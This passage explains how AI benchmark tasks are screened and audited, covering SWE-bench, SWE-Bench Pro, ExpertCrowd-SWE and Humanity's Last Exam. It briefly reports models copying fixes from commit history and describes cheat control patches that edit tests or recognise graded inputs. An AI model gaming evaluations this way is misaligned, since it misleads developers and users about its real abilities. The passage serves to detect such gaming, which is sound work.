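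They also found faults in the program that reads test results from log files. It sometimes read a line of descriptive text as the name of a test, and 271 of the 500 tasks had an incorrect list of tests as a result. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two methods found 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted, including some that both methods found. Reading issue texts and tests would not have revealed the log fault, so a screener also needs to check that the grading program records results correctly.

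The corrections changed 11 of 45 leaderboard rankings, or 24.4%, because many agents had nearly equal scores. Most scores moved little, with the 169 patches averaging fewer than four per agent, or less than one percentage point. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied for first place with an agent called devlo, which fell from 54.2%. The method probably missed some errors, because it used a single model to write the tests and could check only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

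*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) found a larger problem in the patches of three leading agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's existing tests, ignoring failures that concerned only formatting. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points, or about 23 wrong patches per agent.

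They then had a model write tests to expose differences between the AI patches and the reference solutions. The tests exposed differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. In sympy-22714, for example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reports imaginary coordinates when a user turns off automatic evaluation. The AI patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

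A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51 because the issues were too vague about what the code should do. From the 22 clear cases, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6.4 points too high. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The 2024 reviewers had accepted all these issues as clear enough. They may have been right that a competent developer could find a sensible fix, but an issue has to be clearer than that for someone to tell whether any given fix is correct.

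METR applied the strictest standard by asking whether the project's own maintainers would accept each patch. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

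METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than the models' benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

This gap is not a rate of false positives, because maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench isn't meant to test. Other rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, many of the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after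 review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better prompting could close much of it.

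## How other benchmarks screen their tasks, and how to judge the result

SWE-bench Verified soon became "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", as OpenAI put it in 2026. Ganhotra says its scores also appeared in sales decks, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI tools.

Other benchmarks have since adopted similar labels, but for quite different work. For HLE-Verified, reviewers checked the questions in an older exam and often corrected them. SWE-Bench Pro calls all its tasks "human-verified" because people rewrote the descriptions and checked the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* consists of 50 new tasks built on the same idea as an earlier benchmark, ProgramBench, so the name doesn't mean that anyone vetted the original 200.

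### Repairing tasks: SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's 2024 screening could only keep or drop a task, while Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI developers, tried to repair tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 coding tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The tasks come from real changes to each project, as in SWE-bench, but people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements drawn from the reference solution and the tests. Where the tests call a new class or function, the description gives its name, which would have fixed a task like pylint-4551. The team also ran the tests on the reference solution several times to find unreliable tests, and reviewers dropped tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description.

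These steps mainly reduce false negatives. They do little to stop wrong patches from passing, and dropping tests can let more through. In their account of building the dataset, Deng and colleagues also don't say how many reviewers checked each task or how they settled disagreements.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and audited its 731 public tasks that July. An automated filter used each task's description, its tests and models' attempts at it to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests and studied the failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five trained software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.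 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers had to form their own judgement before using the AI analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it. But the filter had already flagged every task they saw, and OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in unflagged tasks as a control, so it is unclear how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. The AI agents were more cautious about calling tasks broken, especially for weak tests. They gave low-coverage tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

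Nobody gave the other 445 tasks this deeper review. If 10% of them are broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to 40%. If reviewers had checked a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found no faults, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 445 were broken.

An independent auditor had already checked 100 random tasks in February 2026, and the most common problem it found was tests that were too lenient. One task asked to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer, because they expected an "is not one of" check to return false for a number that wasn't in the list. OpenAI's filter may have missed many lenient tests, since it relied partly on traces of failed attempts.

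Models also appear to have been passing broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken tasks (10.3/30). If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it would have to pass 58% of the broken ones.

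Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from a project's commit history. The same article cites a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Anyone who rewrites a description therefore needs to compare it with the tests again.

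### Writing new tasks: ExpertCrowd-SWE

After the audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks with tasks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 such tasks by engineers from Toptal, a freelancer network. Each engineer chose a codebase they knew well, then wrote a change request, a reference solution and a grader. The solutions had never been public, so models could not have memorised them.

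Vrdoljak and colleagues tested every grader on answers whose correct grade they already knew. The reference solution had to score 100%, while the untouched code and a patch that only added a comment had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also have further control patches:

- 35 tasks have alternative correct solutions, which must pass.
- 30 tasks have cheats, such as patches that edit the tests or recognise the graded inputs, which must fail.
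- 42 tasks have lazy or empty patches, which must score low.

Control patches can expose both false negatives and false positives without relying on a reviewer to notice a fault while reading. The alternative solutions are especially useful because a reference solution will nearly always pass a test written around it, but 65 tasks have no alternative solution. Alternatives can also share the author's assumptions if the same person writes them, so a screener should ask a second engineer to write one without seeing the reference solution.

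A senior engineer also checked every task and models' attempts at it. But the reviewers came from the same network as the task writers, and Vrdoljak and colleagues list an independent audit of the graders as future work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another set of expert-written coding tasks, had more layers of review. A separate quality-control team reviewed each task, and then three experts audited it independently. They removed a grading criterion only if at least two of the three objected, so a fault that only one expert noticed could remain.

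Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks partly because current models found them difficult. This can raise the share of broken tasks, because models fail impossible tasks as well as hard ones. If 5% of the candidate tasks were impossible and models failed 20% of the sound ones, keeping only the failed tasks would leave 5 impossible tasks for every 19 sound ones, so about 21% of the benchmark would be broken.

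An auditor can start with tasks that have unusual scores. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE compiler task, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. On another task, Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first overall, scored zero in every run, while sixth-placed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the zeros to a rule that gives no credit for changes a project's maintainer would refuse. They may be right, but someone who didn't write the rule should check a result like this.

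### Checking answer keys outside coding

In many other subjects, a grader compares the model's answer with an answer key, so an error in the key has the same effect as a faulty test. The best-studied case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. Question writers had to show that leading models got each question wrong. This favours questions with faulty keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

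In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and gave the answer as oganesson, a synthetic element that is probably a solid. The exam's makers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Their figure would have been 25% if they had counted every answer that drew a single objection, so much of the gap may come from how each group combined its reviewers' opinions.

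In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, several AI models attempted it eight times each, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. For each repair, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the final reviewers chose between them or combined them.

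Fewer than 73% of the original answers may have been wrong. Some repairs may have changed only the worked explanation, and some questions are uncertain because the team lacked the expertise to decide. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on other questions stayed the same, the faulty questions made up about a sixth to a third of the total. That fits the earlier estimates of 18% and 29%.

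Reviewing only a model's failures can introduce a different bias. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, mostly from Yale, audited six benchmarks. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they examined 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and attributed 86 of those failures to the benchmark. After they removed those 86 questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

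Most of this rise comes from the smaller number of questions. The model's original score was equivalent to about 95 correct answers out of 202, and 95 is 82% of the 116 questions that remained. The physicists didn't review questions the model had passed, so any faulty answer key it matched stayed in. Removing questions that one model failed also favours that model over others, which may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14.

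Still, many of the faults Ansari and colleagues found are beyond dispute. On PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, the automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

A specialist's own solution can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then asked the specialists to look again. In each case, the specialist had made a subtle error and the model was right. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. After the runs, an automated analysis of the answers also revealed two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues changed the grading key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

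When a model is about as good at a task as the person who wrote the answer key, checking where the model disagrees with the key is one of the easiest ways to find errors in it. The specialist still has to verify each correction the model suggests, because a confident but wrong derivation could persuade a tired reviewer.

### Reviewing a sample

Automated systems can produce more tasks than experts have time to read. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an AI agent assembles coding tasks from the company's code changes. The agent revises each benchmark until models known to be stronger score higher than weaker ones.

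Three engineers then rated a sample of 30 of the roughly 600 tasks, with one engineer per task. They rated 15 tasks good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. They also judged 58 grades from the AI model that marked the patches, and called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong cases, the AI model had failed a patch for lacking details that were not in the task description.

If such tasks lower every model's score equally, checking that stronger models score higher won't reveal them. The engineers found some, but their sample was too small to show how common such tasks are. With 6 poor tasks out of 30, the true share could be from about 8% to 39%, or roughly 50 to 230 of the 600. Since only one engineer rated each task, we also can't tell how much the ratings depend on the rater. The engineers saw the AI grader's reasoning when they judged its grades, which may have made them more likely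 to agree.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed a larger sample from an automatically generated benchmark that tests whether AI agents know when not to act. Three people each rated the same 100 of its 263 task pairs, and judged 94%, 96% and 98% of them well designed. This is better evidence, but because the raters approved nearly every pair, chance alone would produce about 92% agreement.

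Reading a sample of the tasks can be enough to reject a benchmark or to show which faults to look for, but it can't justify calling the unread tasks "verified".

### What to ask of a "verified" label

- Who reviewed each task? The number of reviewers per task, and their experience with that project or subfield, matter more than the total number of experts. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, had feedback from 71 experts on a benchmark of 406 office tasks, but that total alone doesn't show how many people read each task.
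- Were they independent of the authors? It also helps if the reviewers don't work for a company whose models the benchmark ranks, as OpenAI's and Alibaba's do.
- How did they settle disagreements? If the individual votes are public, readers can apply a stricter or looser rule themselves.
- Did they check for both kinds of error? The best evidence is that different correct solutions pass and plausible wrong ones fail.
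- Are the labels for each task public? As with its February audit, OpenAI didn't publish them for SWE-Bench Pro, according to Ganhotra. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses a cleaned version of that benchmark that leaves out 113 tasks for which evidence of a fault was available, fewer than half of the 249 that OpenAI's engineers judged broken.
- Did anyone review the results after models ran? An audit should include passes as well as failures.

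The public labels are probably the most useful of these, because they let other people check much of the rest.

Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would need its own score. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or vetted the tasks.

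Current practice falls well short of this. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight agent benchmark papers on how fully they described their evaluations, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. Ghaderi was the only scorer and assessed details such as software settings and costs, not faulty tasks. But papers that omit such basic details may well give incomplete accounts of task screening too.

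A full audit trail can conflict with keeping tasks secret. Publishing the unstated details that a test requires would help developers train their models to pass it. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their tasks and kept 76 private, which protects the private ones from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. As a compromise, an outside auditor could check the private tasks and publish only a verdict and a fault type for each. If the models' results on each task were also public, anyone could calculate a second score without the broken tasks.
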